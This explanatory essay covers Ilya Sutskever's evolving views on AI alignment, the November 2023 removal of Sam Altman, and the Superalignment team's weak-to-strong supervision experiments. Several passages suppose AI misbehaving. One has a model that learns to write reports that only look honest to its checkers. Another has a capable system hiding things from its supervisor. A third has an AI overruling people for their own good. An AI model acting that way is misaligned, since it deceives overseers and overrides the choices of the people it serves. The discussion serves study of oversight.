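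The analogy describes a goal but not how to reach it. Human parents come from a long line of ancestors who mostly cared for their young, because those who didn't left fewer descendants. A language model has no such ancestry, and babies don't have to design their parents. In November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever and Patel returned to the puzzle of how evolution shapes what people care about. Sutskever could see how it might make people want food that smells good, because a smell is a chemical that the body can detect. He couldn't see how it made them care about their standing with others, which the brain has to work out from many pieces of information. He had considered whether evolution marks a place in the brain and makes people care about whatever happens there. But some children lose half their brain to surgery and the missing regions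 re-form on the other side, so he rejected the idea and, more than two years after the Superalignment announcement, still had no explanation that satisfied him.

Even as a goal, parental care differs from the one that he and Leike had announced, because good parents don't follow a baby's intent. They take scissors away even if the baby screams. An AI with parental feelings might likewise overrule people for their own good instead of doing what they ask. In March Sutskever had told Patel that he would dislike a world in which governments ran society as an AGI advised. He wanted people to remain "free to make their own mistakes", with the AGI as a safety net. That role is closer to parenting an adult child than a baby, and he didn't explain how a designer would produce one kind of care without the other.

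The MIT Technology Review reporter also asked about a post from February 2022, in which Sutskever had suggested that large neural networks might be slightly conscious. Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had replied that a big wheat field might be slightly pasta in the same way. Sutskever was serious, and compared a chatbot to a Boltzmann brain, a hypothetical brain that forms by chance and then vanishes. He suggested that something might be there during the conversation and gone when it ends. He said he wasn't sure, but found the possibility hard to argue against. That is a weak argument, because there is no agreed test for consciousness, which makes the possibility equally hard to argue for.

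Near the end of the interview, he brought up what would happen once people had prevented AI from going rogue, and whether people would still have a place. He thought it was possible that "many people will choose to become part AI", as CoinMarketCap's *Blurring the Lines to OpenAI’s Vision of a Future* quotes him. Asked whether he would do it himself, he said maybe.

### What he had kept and changed by November 2025

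When Patel interviewed him again, Sutskever still thought the danger lay in how powerful AI could become. "The whole problem is the power," he said. He now connected alignment with current models' poor generalisation. A model may learn human values imperfectly and then pursue them in ways that go wrong, and both failures could be cases of unreliable generalisation. For example, a model trained to write honest reports might learn only to write reports that look honest to the people checking them. The difference would show only when the model reported on something they couldn't check. The Superalignment team had listed generalisation as one strand of its research, but Sutskever now saw it as the central problem.

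His goal had changed more, and he now wanted companies to build AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thought this might be easier than getting AI to care about people alone, because "the AI itself will be sentient". In 2023 he had said only that ChatGPT might be conscious. He argued that empathy arises because brains model other creatures with the same circuits they use to model themselves, since this is efficient. But someone can understand how others feel without caring about them, as a good con artist does.

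Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so people would be a tiny part of what such a system cared about. Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best one. He also thought people might not like the results if a sufficiently powerful system pursued even a sensible goal in a "very single-minded way". He said it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, though he didn't know how.

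He had also lost enthusiasm for a large part of the field's strategy. He complained that self-improving AI was the "one big idea that everyone has been locked into" and said there was something better to build. The 2023 plan had itself relied on AI systems to align their successors. In the Superalignment announcement, he and Leike had written that superintelligence could arrive by 2030, but he now expected a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, in 5 to 20 years.

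In the past year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and early. His new company had planned to go straight to superintelligence, away from the market, but he now said this might change. He argued that people find powerful AI hard to imagine, and that governments and companies will act only when they see it. He expected developers to become "much more paranoid" when they saw it, and fierce competitors to work together on safety. He recalled predicting such cooperation in a talk about three years earlier. He may have meant his TED talk of October 2023, *The exciting, perilous journey toward AGI*, which argued for "unprecedented collaboration", although that was only two years before.

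As he had with Strohband, he worried that in the long term people would stop taking part in their own affairs, and he again quoted the Buddhist saying that change is the only constant. Everyone might have an AI that earned their money, represented them in politics and sent them a short report, which he said would be precarious. His answer was again that people could become part AI, so that they understood whatever the AI understood. He had called that idea "very tempting" in March 2023. In 2025 he told Patel, "I don't like this solution, but it is a solution."

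## How the interviews were reread after November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Sutskever voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news himself (Fortune, 2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Some 700 employees demanded Altman's return, and investors led by Microsoft also pressed for it. On 20 November Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part and threatened to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). The next day the board agreed to take Altman back, and Sutskever lost his board seat. He later testified that he had switched sides to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

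### The safety reading

Mollman published his profile of Sutskever in Fortune on 18 November, under a headline about why Sutskever was "so worried about AI superintelligence going rogue". He drew on the MIT Technology Review interview from October and on the Superalignment announcement, which had mentioned human extinction. He also cited a Bloomberg report in which anonymous sources said that AI safety was central to the dispute, and that Sutskever and Altman disagreed about how quickly to commercialise products and how to limit harm to the public. A week later Musk wanted to know what had scared Sutskever "enough to want to fire" Altman.

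Sutskever gave this reading some support. At a staff meeting after the vote, he rejected the word "coup" and said the board was "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", which was to build AGI that benefits everyone. Employees had also been arguing about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. But a director could cite the same mission to justify removing a chief executive who misled the board about anything important.

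People reasoned that Sutskever must have acted out of concern for safety because he feared superintelligence and led the team working on it. That follows only if he also thought Altman was making superintelligence more dangerous. Someone could share his fear and still want Altman to stay. Leike, who led Superalignment with him, publicly called on the board to resign.

If Sutskever thought Altman was selling products too fast, he didn't say so in public. In March he said that people at OpenAI "see eye to eye", and in the Strohband interview he gave a sympathetic explanation of Altman's Senate testimony. He also defended the release of GPT-4, named competition as the main reason for OpenAI's secrecy, and said the serious danger lay well beyond existing models.

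His silence proves little, however. On 1 October 2025 he gave a deposition in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Musk accuses OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. A lawyer asked how long he had been considering Altman's removal before he proposed it, and he answered, "At least a year." He was therefore considering it throughout his 2023 interviews, and when he sat beside Altman in Tel Aviv.

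The date also counts against the idea that a discovery in 2023 frightened him into acting. He was thinking about removing Altman before OpenAI released GPT-4 and probably before it released ChatGPT, although OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 by then. Fortune (2024) reports that Toner also disputed speculation that a technical advance had alarmed the board. She blamed Altman's dishonesty instead, and said that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

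In the deposition, Sutskever explained the timing in terms of board votes. He agreed that he had been waiting for the board to change, and said he wanted a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, which made a removal feasible.

### The memo and the testimony

The best evidence of Sutskever's reasons is a 52-page memo that he wrote for the three outside directors before the vote. One or more of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots to support what he had told them. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining executives and setting them against each other. He testified that he thought the right response was "termination". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions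 with the directors, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

Most of the examples that lawyers went through in the deposition concern management:

- Altman had told Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.
- He had neither accepted nor rejected demands by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival company Anthropic, to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.
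- He had retaliated subtly against Murati after she criticised him.

Sutskever knew much of this only second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She also told him that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran, for similar behaviour. Sutskever put this in the memo without checking it with the colleague who had told her. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo is strong evidence of what Sutskever believed in November 2023, because he wrote it for the people he was trying to persuade, but much weaker evidence that Altman did everything it describes.

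Sutskever repeated the main accusations at the trial on 11 May 2026. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he said that Altman's behaviour did not help the company move towards "any grand goal", including safe AGI. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports his reasoning that executives can't achieve such a goal without correct information. But he also criticised the other directors for rushing the process, being inexperienced and accepting poor legal advice.

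Sutskever's OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion when he testified, so he had a financial reason not to call the company unsafe. But his testimony was critical of Altman and matched a memo written two and a half years earlier.

A review by the law firm WilmerHale had reached a similar conclusion about the board as a whole. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. According to the summary, the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. WilmerHale also found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal and that the board had given him no chance to answer the complaints.

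The summary is imperfect evidence. OpenAI didn't publish the full report, and the two directors who oversaw the review, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. The summary also describes a collective decision, and the four directors who made it may have had different reasons. However, Toner had no interest in protecting Altman, and her account is consistent with the summary. According to Fortune, she testified in 2026 that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to board oversight.

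### Where safety and honesty overlapped

A dispute over safety policy, such as how much to test a model before releasing it, is different from a dispute over whether the people who make or oversee those decisions can believe what they are told. If Altman had openly argued that a new model needed no safety review, other executives could have disagreed with him without accusing him of dishonesty. A lie about someone's job title would have raised a question of honesty unrelated to safety.

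One episode in the memo involved both. OpenAI's deployment safety board reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need this review. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and found that his account differed from Altman's. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said, "No." She made sure the model went through the review anyway.

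The deposition identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had given the episode a section of the memo and classed it as lying. He admitted that he had never discussed it with Kwon and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. That suggests he cared more about the false statement than about any danger from the model. It may also explain how WilmerHale could rule out product safety as a cause even though the memo described a dispute over a safety review.

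Murati, the memo's main source, agreed with much of Sutskever's complaint but not with his remedy. She described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that by the autumn of 2023 he was "not always" candid with her, and that he undermined her and set executives against each other. She also criticised the board's decision, saying that it had put OpenAI "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

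The journalist Karen Hao's reporting gives the best support for a safety motive. Her Atlantic article, adapted from her book *Empire of AI*, draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. She writes that in the summer of 2023 Sutskever told new researchers that OpenAI would build a bunker before it released AGI. By then he was spending about half his time on safety, and he seemed to people around him both more excited and more afraid than before. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises the article, he told three board members that he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI".

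That remark connects his fear to his complaint. A person who expects AGI to be extremely powerful will worry more about a dishonest chief executive than someone who expects an ordinary software product will. On this account, the interviews help explain why Altman's honesty mattered so much to Sutskever, but the accusation itself came from what he had seen and heard inside the company. The account doesn't establish the claim by Bloomberg's sources that he wanted slower releases or stricter tests, and neither the memo's known examples nor his testimony shows him making that case to the board.

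He was also at odds with Toner, his ally in the safety reading. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as he remembered it, praised Anthropic. He told the lawyers that he thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported removing her from the board. After the dismissal, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no.

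### The Guardian film and the TED talk

In early November 2023 the Guardian released a short film of interviews with Sutskever that had been shot between 2016 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed. In it he warns that AI could make possible "infinitely stable dictatorships". He also compares the way a very capable AI might treat people with the way people treat animals, which they are fond of but don't ask for permission before building a motorway. A viewer who found the film after the board's vote could easily take these remarks for his latest thinking.

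The film shows that Sutskever's fears were sincere and long-standing. He had worked alongside Altman for years while holding them, so they are a poor explanation for what he did in one particular week.

Sutskever recorded his TED talk on 17 October, a month before the vote, and TED released it only after the crisis. The talk is much more hopeful than the film. He predicted that as AI became more capable, people would see how powerful it was going to be, and that governments and rival companies would cooperate out of self-interest. As evidence, he pointed to companies that were starting to share safety research, and to OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another company, and help it, if that company was far ahead and very close to AGI. He did not complain about Altman or OpenAI.

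On the weekend after the dismissal, the remaining directors discussed a proposal a little like that promise, a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were much more supportive. It soon fell through over practical obstacles. His opposition didn't contradict the talk, because nobody was then on the verge of AGI. But Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and built their company's reputation on safety. If Sutskever's main aim had been to put OpenAI in more cautious hands, he might have been expected to welcome the proposal more.

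### What became of Superalignment

The Superalignment team published its best-known result a month after the crisis. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), by Collin Burns, Leike, Sutskever and others, addressed how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do. The researchers had no superhuman system to test, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superintelligence.

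They trained the small model on correct answers and then had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They trained the large model on those labels and trained a copy of it on correct ones. They then measured how much of the gap between the small model and the copy the large model recovered. For example, if the small model scores 60% and the copy scores 90%, a large model that scores 75% has recovered half the gap.

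The large models consistently did better than their supervisors. The researchers then changed the training so that a model could keep a high-confidence answer that differed from the label. With this change, GPT-4, supervised by a far weaker model at the level of GPT-2, recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks and performed about as well as GPT-3.5. This suggests that a weak supervisor can sometimes bring out abilities a strong model already has without passing on the supervisor's mistakes.

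The method did much worse on the task closest to real alignment work, learning which chatbot answers people prefer, as models do in RLHF. Ordinary training on the weak labels recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task. The experiment was also easier than the real problem because GPT-4 had learned from text by people who knew the right answers, while a superintelligence might know things that nobody has written down. GPT-4 also wasn't trying to hide anything from its supervisor, the danger Sutskever had described to Patel.

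The team lasted only five more months. Sutskever's departure became public on 14 May 2024, as Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He later testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Leike's reasons were very different. He complained that safety had "taken a backseat" at OpenAI, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He had disagreed with its leaders about priorities "for quite some time", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. So OpenAI did have a serious dispute over safety policy, and it involved Sutskever's closest colleague on the subject. But Leike made it public six months after the vote, and he had sided against the board in November.

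OpenAI dissolved the team within days and said it would integrate the work into its wider research. On 21 May, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received the computing power it was promised, according to people familiar with its work. Leike had already written publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" in recent months (quoted in Lawfare).

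The shortfall is hard to calculate because the pledge ran over four years and wasn't reserved for one team. If OpenAI had delivered the computing power at an even rate, only about a fifth of the total would have been due by May 2024. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it still had time to keep its promise, but that argument became much weaker after OpenAI dissolved the team. It also wouldn't explain why the team's leader had trouble getting enough computing power for his research.

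Other groups at OpenAI still worked on catastrophic risks, so Lawfare went further than the evidence when it concluded that the company no longer took them seriously. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that in 2024 she belonged to a team that studied the risks of AGI, including the concentration of power in a few companies. But OpenAI disbanded that team too, later that year. A former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) said that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left by August 2024. Burns was among them.

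The Superalignment team's deadline for solving the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment is July 2027, seven months from now. Its founders wanted a solution that would convince the machine learning and safety communities, and nobody has produced one yet. Leike moved to Anthropic to continue his alignment research, and Sutskever is pursuing safe superintelligence at his own company. WIRED reports that at the trial in 2026, Sutskever still described the team's work as the most important at OpenAI "for the long term".
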